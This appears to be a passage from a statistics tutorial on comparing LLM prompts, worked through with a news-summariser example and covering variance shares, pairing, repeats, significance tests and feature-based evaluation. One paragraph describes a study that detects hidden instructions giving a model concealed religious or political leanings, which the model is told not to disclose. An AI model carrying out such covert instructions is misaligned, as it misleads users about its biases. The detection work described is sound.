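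With only two summaries per article, this calculation understates the random variation between repeats, because each article's average still includes some of it. The standard correction raises the share due to repeats to about 14%.

### Adding prompts and models

Suppose the second prompt, which averaged 64 words, gave these results.

| Article | First prompt | Second prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
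| Court ruling | 66 | 68 | +2 |
| Election report | 90 | 68 | −22 |
| Football match | 54 | 56 | +2 |
| **Average** | **70** | **64** | **−6** |

The average change of six words describes none of the three articles. The second prompt makes election reports much shorter and the others slightly longer, which statisticians call an interaction between prompt and input. If the team also tries several models, there can be interactions with the model too. A mixed model has a separate term for each source:

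$$y_{ipmk} = \mu + a_i + b_p + c_m + (ab)_{ip} + (ac)_{im} + (bc)_{pm} + (abc)_{ipm} + e_{ipmk}$$

Here *y* is the length of repeat *k* for article *i*, prompt *p* and model *m*, and *μ* is the overall average.

| Term | Source | Meaning for the news summariser |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Input | Some articles get longer summaries whatever the prompt or model |
| *b* | Prompt | One prompt gives longer summaries on average |
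| *c* | Model | One model is wordier on average |
| *(ab)* | Input and prompt | A prompt shortens election reports but not match reports |
| *(ac)* | Input and model | One model writes more than another about court cases only |
| *(bc)* | Prompt and model | One model obeys a length limit that another ignores |
| *(abc)* | All three | A prompt shortens election reports, but only with one model |
| *e* | Repeat | The model writes a different summary when it runs again |

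The statistical model is called "mixed" because some of its terms can be random draws from a larger population and others deliberate choices. The articles are normally random draws. A team that has settled on one language model can drop every term that involves *c*. Researchers in language testing have long used this approach to study human raters. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related kind of model for AI benchmarks.

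In the example with two prompts and one model, the variances are 96 for the articles, 9 for the prompt and 32 for the interaction between them. If repeats vary as much under the second prompt as under the first, they add about 26. On that assumption, the prompt accounts for only about 5.5% of the variance in single summaries, and its interaction with the articles accounts for about 20%.

### What happens with one output per prompt

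Suppose the team tests ten prompts on one article with one summary each, and that all ten would produce summaries of the same average length in the long run. In the small table, the lengths of repeated summaries have a standard deviation of about seven words. With that much noise, the longest of the ten summaries will on average be about 22 words longer than the shortest. Without repeats, the team can't measure the noise, so an analysis with only a prompt term will attribute all of the variance to the prompts.

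With *K* outputs per prompt, the expected variance between the prompts' averages on one article is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{K}$$

where σ²_prompt includes the prompt's interaction with that article. With one output, all of the sampling noise goes into the apparent prompt effect. With 100 outputs, only a hundredth of it does. Haase and colleagues compare the mistake to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in experimental psychology, where researchers treat one random sample as if it stood for everything they might have sampled.

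Testing more articles also helps. With 1,000 articles and one summary of each, sampling noise moves a prompt's average length by only about 0.2 words. But the team still can't distinguish sampling noise from the interaction between prompt and article. If the second prompt gives an unusually short summary of one election report, the cause may be how the prompt handles such reports, or it may be chance.

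### Originality and the number of ideas

Haase and colleagues generated enough repeats to separate these sources of variation. In December 2025 they ran 12 models on 10 prompts, with 100 outputs for each combination, or 12,000 in all. Every prompt asked for creative uses of a plastic bottle. An automatic scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each output.

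| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt and model together | 12% | 11% |
| Repeats | 11% | 34% |

The share of variation due to the prompt depends on which feature of the output is measured, even for one task and one set of models. In the same 12,000 outputs, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in one feature and 4% in another.

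The 36% also depends on which prompts were in the set. One was a plain baseline. Five used a deliberate strategy, such as giving an example or telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Four made minor changes, such as rewording the baseline or adding spelling mistakes. Three of the strategies raised average originality from 3.49 to between 3.81 and 3.89, while the minor changes left it between 3.48 and 3.63. The variance in average scores is roughly seven times as large across all ten prompts as across the baseline and its four minor variations, so the prompt would have accounted for a much smaller share of the variation in a study of minor changes alone.

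The "most creative person" prompt shows the interaction between prompt and model most clearly. It raised Grok 4.1's originality from 3.52 to 4.39, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 3.39 to 3.51. A developer who tried the prompt on Llama because it worked on Grok would probably see little improvement.

Prompts account for a negligible share of the variation in the number of ideas, but Haase and colleagues mislead when they call the effect itself negligible, because the baseline prompt gave about 58 ideas on average and the "most creative person" prompt about 20. The share is small because the models differ so much. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas and most of the others fewer than 50, and GPT 5.1's count also varied enormously between repeats. The published means and standard deviations imply that, within a single model, prompts account for about 70% of the variance in the number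 of ideas for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 23% for GPT 5.1. Shares like these are more relevant to a news team that uses one model, because differences between models don't affect its summaries.

The study does not estimate how much variation is due to the input because it used only one object. Haase and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of object made little difference to creativity scores, but news articles surely differ more than household objects do.

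The reported 95% interval for the prompts' share of the variation in originality, 35.8% to 37.1%, is also too narrow for general claims about prompts. It comes from resampling outputs within the same 120 combinations of prompt and model, so it does not cover the uncertainty from having chosen these ten prompts. That uncertainty can be large. In a tutorial with simulated ratings and four prompts, Kishore (2026, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*) estimated the prompt variance at 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which are easy to add.

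### Why other studies give different shares

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report that the prompt accounts for a much larger share of the variance on tasks with right answers. They took standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and altered the questions in ways that should not change the answer, by adding typos, extra spaces, rows of quotation marks or personas, or by paraphrasing. They divided each model's variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. The versions accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models, and for more than 25% in the two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

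Each version of each question was run only once, so the share of variation attributed to the version also includes sampling noise. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe this share as an upper bound. They ran Claude at temperature 0, which probably keeps the noise fairly low but doesn't remove it.

Messing's estimate for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, is much lower than that of Romanou and colleagues, who attribute more than half of the variance to their changes. In his mixed model, all the terms that involve the prompt add up to 2.7% of the variance, or 6.1% in a version better suited to right-or-wrong scores.

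Much of the gap arises because the two studies divide up the variance of different quantities. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues analyze single answers, so every answer that flips between versions counts. Messing analyzes the estimated average accuracy, where flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two wordings each score 70% on 100 questions, but each gets ten right that the other gets wrong. The wording accounts for about 24% of the variance by the *Brittlebench* method, even though it doesn't change the average.

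The choice of prompt can also matter when it explains little of the variance. Suppose one prompt succeeds on 80% of articles and another on 70%. Most teams would care a great deal about that ten-point difference, but it accounts for only about 1.3% of the variance in single pass-or-fail results. Nearly all the variance is between passes and failures under the same prompt.

Averaging over many inputs can greatly increase the prompt's share of the variance. In the word-count example, the prompt accounted for 5.5% of the variance in single summaries. If someone picks one of the two prompts at random and runs it on 1,000 articles, the variance from articles, interactions and repeats shrinks a thousandfold, from about 154 to 0.15. The prompt's variance stays at 9, so its share of the variance in the average rises to about 98%. Messing's 2.7% is for a design with 200 questions, four wordings, three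 models and eight repeats. More questions and fewer wordings would have raised it.

The studies also made very different kinds of changes to the prompt. Messing required the four wordings to keep the task and answer format the same, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Romanou and colleagues mostly damaged or decorated the question itself, which for the news team would be more like putting typos into the articles than rewriting the instruction. The most harmful change to words or spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. For GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. The paraphrase figures are probably more relevant to a team choosing between two sensible instructions.

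The model and the task also matter. Small open models were often much more sensitive to prompt changes. When prompts were padded with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 22 points in the worst case, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost about two. On four of the six multiple-choice benchmarks, differences between questions accounted for most of the variance. In another of Messing's examples, on rating the safety of model responses, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of LLM judge contributed far more.

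The share of variance due to repeats also differs between studies. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies 30 times each on six tasks. A strategy is a procedure such as writing out the steps or searching through several partial solutions. Repeats alone accounted for 1.2% of the variance when they compared strategies and 0.6% when they compared models, far below the 11% and 34% in the creative task.

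But the repeat term in that analysis only captures shifts that affect a whole run. For the news team, it would be large if every summary on Tuesday were longer than on Monday. If one summary is longer in the second run and another is shorter, those differences go into the unexplained remainder, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. Most of that remainder is probably sampling noise, because the analysis had already accounted for the task, the item and the way each system handles each item. The 1% therefore doesn't show that repeats are unnecessary. On one question-answering task, the best strategy beat its closest competitor in only 77% of paired runs.

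| Study | What differed between prompts | Variance of | Prompt share | Repeat share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | Strategies and minor changes | One output's score | 36% | 11% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | Strategies and minor changes | One output's count | 4% | 34% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, padding, personas, paraphrases | Single right or wrong answers | About half for most open models, over 25% for commercial ones | Included in the prompt share |
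| Messing, MMLU | Four equivalent wordings | Average accuracy | 2.7% | Under 1% |
| Potatmitis and colleagues | Wording not varied in this analysis | Single item scores | Not measured | About 1% for whole runs, with most other noise in the remainder |

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the variation that researchers attribute to prompts comes from how they score the answers. Messing, for example, left out a fifth wording because it did not ask the model to answer with a letter, and many responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variation attributed to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%. The model might have answered correctly with a longer limit.

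Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of problem explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. A common way to score multiple-choice questions ignores the model's written answer and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an LLM judge compared the written answers with the correct ones instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

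The rankings of the four open models also became more stable. On the same questions, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from about 0.30 to 0.92. Software that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results on a set of maths problems, so an LLM judge isn't essential for this.

Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates and mostly agreed with the judge. Their labels also show that some sensitivity to the prompt is real. Across the six benchmarks, only 73% of questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% were. Hua and colleagues therefore have good evidence that average scores are more stable than earlier work suggested, but weaker evidence that prompts have little effect on individual answers. Those individual effects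 matter to someone who reads a single summary, even if the average over 1,000 articles stays the same.

Vague prompts can exaggerate sensitivity as well. A model given a film review and no instruction may continue the text instead of judging whether the review is positive. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the allowed answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% between the minimal prompts, but only by 2 to 3% between the clear ones.

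Clear instructions did not always help. When Pecher and colleagues tested models on sorting news stories by topic and scored them by the probabilities of the labels, clear instructions did worse than minimal prompts for every model. Adding two examples of each category was the most consistent remedy. The models had only 3 to 13 billion parameters, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the strongest current models.

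Older results were more dramatic than these. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported a spread of 76 percentage points from formatting alone, a figure Messing cites. It was an important warning at the time, but it is a poor guide to how much a clear prompt's results will vary with a current model and careful scoring.

The news team can have the same problem even with a word count. Suppose one prompt leads the model to begin with "Here is a summary of the article you provided", and the script counts those nine words. The prompt will then appear to lengthen the summaries, although it has only added an introduction that the website could remove.

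### Which words made the difference

A variance share treats each prompt as a single unit. One of the successful prompts in the creative task told the model to forget what plastic bottles are for, to think across fields such as art and survival, and to be bold and weird. It raised average originality from 3.49 to 3.88, but the 36% share doesn't show which of these instructions helped, or whether one alone would have been enough. The share also doesn't show whether prompts raised or lowered originality, since it would be the same if every prompt that raised originality had lowered it by the same amount.

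Finding the cause requires prompts that differ in only one respect. Haase and colleagues came close with a prompt that mostly repeated the baseline but asked for ideas with "no titles or colons". The models followed this instruction almost perfectly, but it also had an unintended effect on the ideas themselves, and the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points. Several models normally put a short title and a colon before each idea, and without the titles, these models converged on the same phrases.

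Suppose the news team's second prompt added a three-sentence limit and a request to write for readers new to the subject. To separate the effects of these additions, the team needs to test the prompt with neither, with each one alone, and with both. The outputs might average 70 words with neither, 58 with only the limit, 76 with only the request, and 64 with both. The limit removes 12 words and the request adds six. A team that tested only the prompts with neither addition and with both would see a drop of six words, and might conclude that the sentence limit has half its actual effect.

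## Comparing two prompts: pairing, repeats and the number of inputs

On the same three articles, the news team's second prompt gave summaries that were six words shorter on average than the first prompt's. Whether that difference is more than noise depends on its standard error, which the team can usually reduce by comparing the prompts article by article.

### Why pairing helps

Suppose the team ignores that both prompts ran on the same articles. The article averages are 66, 90 and 54 words under the first prompt and 68, 68 and 56 under the second. Their sample variances, which divide by one less than the number of articles, are 336 and 48. The variances of the two overall averages add, so the variance of their difference is (336 + 48)/3 = 128, and the standard error is about 11.3 words.

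In a paired comparison, the team first subtracts one prompt's result from the other's for each article. The changes are +2, −22 and +2 words, with a variance of 192, so the standard error is √(192/3), or 8.0 words. The data are the same, but the error is smaller because of a general rule about differences:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

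The covariance is positive when articles that get long summaries under one prompt also tend to get long summaries under the other. Here it is 96, so the variance falls by twice that, from 384 to 192. Running each prompt on a separate set of three articles would make the covariance zero, and the variance would not fall. Wang compares this to exams, where a student who scored 60% on last year's paper may only have had easier questions than one who scored 50% on this year's. The same gap on the same paper is better evidence that the first student is stronger.

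Pairing doesn't reduce sampling noise. The model draws each summary independently, so an unusually long summary under one prompt has no tendency to coincide with a long one under the other. Only repeats reduce that part. Miller combines the two in one formula, which for *N* inputs and *K* outputs per prompt and input is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{K}\right)}$$

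Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances between repeats under each prompt. ω² is the variance, across articles, of the difference between the prompts that would remain after averaging infinitely many repeats for each article.

The team can calculate the standard error without knowing these variances. It averages the repeats for each article and prompt, subtracts one prompt's average from the other's for each article, and divides the standard deviation of the *N* differences by √*N*. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of six models' advice on quitting smoking, uses this method to test the effect of an added instruction. It has 240 outputs per model and condition, five for each of 48 combinations of persona and question, but it bases its tests on the 48 averages because repeats are not independent.

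Articles may not be independent either. If the collection has ten reports of the same match, the second prompt will probably affect the results for all ten in a similar way. Miller corrects for this by adding up the deviations from the overall average difference for all articles on the same story, then squaring each story's total. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error of a single model's score was about three times the uncorrected one.

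### A worked example with 200 articles

In this example with invented values, the editors mark each summary as a pass or a failure, and the team tests both prompts on 200 articles. Under each prompt, the input variance is 0.06 and the repeat variance is 0.15. They add up to 0.21, the variance of pass-or-fail results when 70% pass. For the paired difference, the input variance ω² is 0.02.

| Design | Variance per article | Standard error (points) | Smallest observed difference that passes a 5% test (points) |
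|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one output | 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.42 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Paired, one output | 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| Paired, five repeats | 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Paired, unlimited repeats | 0.02 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Each standard error is √(variance/200). The last column is 1.96 times the standard error. If the prompts were equally good, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

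Pairing alone helps only a little here, because most of the variance is sampling noise. Five repeats would reduce the standard error to 3.0 points without pairing and 2.0 with it. No number of repeats can reduce it below 1.0, because the remaining error comes from the choice of these 200 articles.

The last column is easy to misread. If the second prompt is truly 3.9 points better, a paired test with five repeats will detect this only about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below 3.9 as above it. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points in this design and 11.2 points with one output. Miller turns this round to give the number of inputs needed to detect a true difference δ:

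$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + (\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

For a five-point difference, the team would need about 1,005 articles with one output per prompt, or about 251 with five repeats.

### Evidence on how much repeats help

The value of repeats depends on how large sampling noise is relative to input noise, and two recent studies seem to disagree on this. Wang (December 2025, since revised) analysed millions of answers to individual benchmark questions and split the noise in the score difference between two models into sampling noise and input noise, for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The two variances add up to the total variance of the difference, as they do for a single score, by the law of total variance.

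Wang illustrates the gains with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed to pass a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaging repeats | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaging repeats | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Wang found that paired sampling noise is larger than paired input noise on most benchmarks. On 500 maths problems, the standard error from input noise was typically less than half that from sampling noise. Wang therefore recommends averaging over repeats to detect much smaller differences.

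Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, are far less enthusiastic. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each, and calculated how much endless repeats could reduce the variance of each model's score. Compared with a single run, the largest possible reduction factor is

$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{input}}}$$

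For the median model this factor was 1.34, so repeats could narrow a confidence interval by at most 14%. For the model with the highest factor, the limit was 23%. The limits were low because on average about 80% of the problems either passed in all five runs or failed in all five.

Zhou and colleagues calculated their limit for a single score, where input noise includes all the variation in difficulty between problems. But Wang's main finding is about paired differences, where most of that variation cancels out. In the worked example with 200 articles, the reduction factor is 3.5 for one prompt's score (1 + 0.15/0.06) and 16 for the paired difference (1 + 0.30/0.02).

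Figures from both papers support this explanation. In Wang's HumanEval table, averaging reduces the standard error by about a third without pairing, and by half to three quarters with it. Zhou and colleagues say that their paired design could not detect differences between the two prompts of less than about five points at 80% power. This implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, or a variance of about 0.032 per problem. For a typical model, sampling noise would account for about 0.020 of that variance after five runs, leaving roughly 0.01 for input noise. With one run, sampling noise would be about 0.10, or ten times the input noise. This calculation is rough because the five-point figure is rounded, but it suggests that repeats were much more useful for comparing the prompts than for scoring one model.

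Pairing probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, which keeps repeats similar. Wang found the usual pattern at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, but on one coding benchmark input noise was larger at 0.2, even for paired differences. Total noise was about the same at both temperatures, which is consistent with Miller's warning about lowering the temperature.

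### What carries over from models to prompts

All of Wang's evidence comes from comparing models, and Zhou and colleagues also mostly compare models. The formulas apply to any two sets of scores on the same inputs, so they hold unchanged for prompts, though the size of each kind of noise may differ.

Two prompts for the same model usually have more in common than two models do. If the model can't follow a confusing court report, both prompts will probably fail on it. Shared failures like this increase the covariance and make pairing more useful. Wang expects pairing to help more when the systems are similar, and saw this in two training runs that started from the same model. The standard error from input noise there was about a sixth of that from sampling noise.

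But a new instruction can affect some inputs much more than others, as the second prompt does with election reports, and repeats can't remove the uncertainty that comes from how many of those inputs happen to be in the sample. Wang's data also consist only of right-or-wrong scores, and lengths and tone ratings may behave differently.

The news team can find out with a pilot of two or three repeats per article, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. The variation between repeats gives σ₁² and σ₂². To get ω², the team takes the variance of the article-by-article differences and subtracts the sampling noise that remains in them, (σ₁² + σ₂²)/*K*. In the three-article table, if repeats vary equally under both prompts, about 51 of the variance of 192 is sampling noise. In one of Wang's tests with five repeats, estimates made without this subtraction were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

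### Spending a limited budget

If generating outputs is the only cost, it is always better to spend the money on new inputs than on repeats. In the worked example, 2,000 summaries could cover 200 articles with five repeats per prompt, for a standard error of 2.0 points, or all 1,000 articles once per prompt, for a standard error of 1.8. Each new article adds both a new input and a new random draw, so it reduces both kinds of noise.

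Repeats become worthwhile when inputs are expensive. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of repeats for a single score is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{input}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{input}}}{c_{\text{output}}}}$$

where *c* is the cost of adding one input or generating one output. With their typical variances, five runs would be best only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. For a paired comparison, ω² replaces the input variance, the repeat variances of both prompts count, and each repeat costs two outputs. In the worked example, five repeats would then be best if an article cost only about 3.3 times as much as a summary. The news team already has its articles, so one output each is a sensible default. If an editor first had to list the facts that each summary should contain, repeats would make more sense.

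The repeats also needn't be spread evenly. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between covering more tasks and repeating selected ones. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on a coding benchmark, their intervals, again for single scores, were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

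Messing extends the calculation to several wordings of a prompt. For one model at one temperature, with the smaller terms merged, his projection for an average score over *N* inputs, *V* wordings and *K* repeats is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{input}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{input}\times\text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVK}$$

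Adding more inputs doesn't shrink the second term. Messing tested the projection on 200 questions from the MMLU exam benchmark by comparing three plans that used the same number of model calls. The first plan asked each question three times, and the second asked each question once and used as many questions as possible. The third used a 30-question pilot to decide what to add next, and added questions until they ran out and then new wordings. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of the pilot-guided plan. Asking each question once did well at first, but stopped improving when the questions ran out. With more calls, the pilot-guided plan had about half the error of asking each question once.

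Messing was estimating a model's accuracy across all reasonable wordings, so differences between wordings counted as noise. A team choosing between two exact prompts wants to measure those differences. It needs extra wordings only if it wants to draw a broader conclusion, for example that asking for three sentences works better than asking for 70 words. With one wording of each request, it can't tell whether the request itself or its phrasing made the difference.

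### Choosing a test

For pass-or-fail results with one output per prompt and input, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the articles on which both prompts pass or both fail. If *b* articles pass only under the first prompt and *c* only under the second, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 passes a 5% test. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the test to prompts that combine requirements on format, persona and urgency, all tested on the same 164 programming problems.

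Suppose that on 200 articles the second prompt fixes 30 failures and causes 14 new ones, a net gain of 16 articles, or eight percentage points. The statistic is 256/44, or 5.8, and an exact version of the test gives a probability of about 2% that prompts of equal quality would differ at least this much. If the second prompt instead fixed 58 failures and caused 42, the net gain would be the same, but the statistic would be 2.6 and the probability about 13%. The more results change in both directions, the more easily chance can produce a net gain of 16.

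*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) uses the exact version of McNemar's test to compare three prompts for sorting documents. The smallest difference the test could detect was about 0.35 percentage points with 38,377 documents and 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001. This is about what the formula predicts, since 38 times as many inputs should make the error about six times smaller.

Word counts and other continuous measurements need a different test. The standard one is a paired *t*-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error. It assumes that the differences are normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for their average to be.

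Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, checked this assumption for prompts that summarise scientific abstracts. They tested a baseline prompt and six alternatives on eight abstracts with six models, which gave 48 paired differences for each alternative and metric. In 28 of 60 checks, the differences departed significantly from a normal distribution. The researchers therefore used two methods that don't assume one:

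- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then compares the total rank of the increases with that of the decreases.
- The bootstrap draws a new set of 48 differences at random from the original 48, with replacement, and calculates the median. After 10,000 such draws, the spread of the medians gives a confidence interval.

Jaaouine and King accepted an effect only if it passed both the bootstrap and the Wilcoxon test, and 30% of the significant results passed only the bootstrap. They credit the Wilcoxon test with preventing overestimates. But they corrected only the Wilcoxon results for the number of comparisons, so the correction may explain much of the difference between the tests. Both tests also treated the 48 differences as independent, although they came from only eight abstracts.

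These methods can also test something other than what the team wants to know. Suppose the second prompt shortens 30 election reports by 22 words each and lengthens 70 other articles by two. The average change is −5.2 words, with a standard error of about 1.1, so a paired *t*-test would easily detect it. But the median change is +2 words, and the rank totals in the Wilcoxon test are nearly equal, at 2,565 for the decreases and 2,485 for the increases, so that test would detect no difference. If the team cares about the average length, it should test the average. With several hundred articles, the *t*-test is usually safe for this even when the individual differences look far from normal, and with fewer the team can bootstrap the average instead of the median.

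### Testing whether the outputs differ at all

All these tests need a measurement. A team that has rewritten a prompt for clarity may just want to know whether the summaries have changed in any way. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe a permutation test for this, which Levin and colleagues had developed to detect copied prompts. For the news summariser it would work as follows:

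1. Generate several summaries of each article under both prompts.
2. Convert each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
3. Average the embeddings for each prompt and calculate how similar the two averages are.
4. For each article, mix the summaries from both prompts, deal them at random into two groups, and recalculate the similarity.
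5. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the random groups are at least as dissimilar as the real ones.

If that happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the outputs differ by more than chance would explain. Shuffling within each article works like pairing, because each article always contributes equally to both groups.

Kröger and Barkett used the test to detect hidden instructions that gave a model religious or political leanings. They asked about general religious or political topics, and in the political experiment the instructions told the model not to mention its beliefs. Across seven experiments with four models, the test missed 10 of 454 altered prompts and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unaltered ones. It compares only average embeddings, so it could miss a prompt that makes summaries more varied without changing their average embedding.

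The test can be too sensitive for choosing a prompt. Kröger and Barkett point out that it can detect even typing errors in an instruction, which are unlikely to affect a model's position on anything important. It will nearly always detect a difference between two meaningfully different prompts, but it doesn't measure which one produces better summaries.

### Differences that matter

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and the other with a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the one-point difference can't be detected. With enough repeats it becomes significant, but so would a difference of a hundredth of a point.

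The team should therefore decide before the test how large a difference would justify a change. Suppose the editors think a gain of less than three points isn't worth switching prompts for. If the second prompt is one point better with a standard error of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the difference is statistically significant but too small to justify switching. If it is four points better with a standard error of 4.0, the interval runs from about −4 to 12. That result isn't significant, but it doesn't show that the prompts are equally good, so the team needs more data.

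For some measurements, nobody knows what counts as a large change. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares the prompt change under study with a baseline change. For each input, it measures how far the change under study moves the model's output, subtracts how far the baseline change moves it, and runs a paired *t*-test on the differences. The news team could compare the effect of switching to its second prompt with that of harmlessly rewording the first. If the rewording changes the summaries just as much, the team has little reason to credit the new instructions.

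The metric may also be a poor guide. In Jaaouine and King's study, repeating two randomly chosen sentences from the abstract at the end of the prompt raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.68. The scores measure how similar the summary is to the abstract, and the researchers take higher similarity as a sign of fewer hallucinations. But copying more of the abstract also raises the score, and nobody read the summaries to check which had happened.

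Even a real gain on a good metric can hide a loss on one type of input. If the second prompt did two points better on ordinary articles but 30 points worse on the rare criminal trial reports, the overall pass rate would still rise by about 1.4 points. The team therefore needs to compare the prompts on the trial reports separately.

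## Describing outputs by features instead of a single quality score

Editors usually care about several properties of a summary, and word count is only one of them. They may also start from a goal such as "academic" or "good for teenagers", which no program can count directly. Lee and colleagues' visual tool, Awesum, lets people break such a goal into features, set a target range for each, and see how many summaries fall within those ranges.

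In half-hour pilot interviews, the interviewers asked six participants how they would evaluate a prompt for "academic" summaries. The participants couldn't name suitable criteria, but when shown a list of feature metrics, all six agreed that these would work. Once "academic" is split into complex, very formal and neutral in tone, a program can test any number of summaries for it. The participants' agreement is fairly weak evidence for the method, because the interviewers supplied the list and nobody had to write or test a real prompt. But the interviews show that people can have a clear-sounding goal and still not know how to check whether it has been met.

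Five of the six interviewees preferred that a tool explain its features with a short description in words rather than the exact formula, and three doubted that a formula could represent complexity well. One warned that prompt writers "should not optimize for the formula", because language models represent complexity in more depth than a formula does. Awesum therefore mostly shows levels, such as "High School", instead of raw scores.

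The resulting workflow has four tasks:

1. **Select features.** The user chooses the features that matter and a target range for each.
2. **Find examples.** The user looks for existing summaries within those ranges and reads them.
3. **Refine the prompt.** The user picks a small set of test articles, writes a prompt and runs it on them.
4. **Evaluate.** The user checks which features miss their ranges and revises the prompt.

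If the summaries in the target ranges don't read as academic, users can correct the ranges before judging any prompt. This makes the criteria less likely to change halfway through a comparison.

### The six features

Awesum measures six features with ordinary programs. Lee and colleagues left out LLM judges partly because, in their test, a judge often gave the same summary different scores.

| Feature | What the program measures | Levels |
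|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 100 minus the Flesch Reading Ease score | Elementary (0–10), Middle School (10–40), High School (40–50), College (50–90), Professional (90–100) |
| Formality | Variety of vocabulary | Informal (under 60), Standard (60–100), Formal (100–200), Very Formal (over 200) |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone of the words | Negative (below −0.3), Neutral, Positive (above 0.3) |
| Faithfulness | Share of the article's main names that appear in the summary | Bad (under 0.25), Low (0.25–0.4), Average (0.4–0.6), Good (over 0.6) |
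| Naturalness | Sentence length and grammatical depth | Bad (under 0.435), Low (0.435–0.607), Average (0.607–0.715), Good (over 0.715) |
| Length | Number of words | Short (under 100), Mid (100–300), Long (300–500), Very Long (over 500) |

**Complexity** comes from a readability formula of the 1940s:

$$\text{complexity} = 100 - \left(206.835 - 1.015\cdot\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\cdot\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}\right)$$

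The part in brackets is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for easier text. (One diagram in the paper has 1.105 instead of 1.015, apparently a misprint.) A summary with 60 words, 4 sentences and 90 syllables averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. Its Flesch score is 206.8 − 15.2 − 126.9, or about 65, so its complexity is 35, which is at the Middle School level. Another summary, with 60 words, 3 sentences and 102 syllables, has a Flesch score of 206.8 − 20.3 − 143.8, or about 43, so its complexity is 57, which is at the College level. Of the 22-point difference, 17 points come from longer words and only 5 from longer sentences, so a team that wanted to simplify the second summary should ask for shorter words first.

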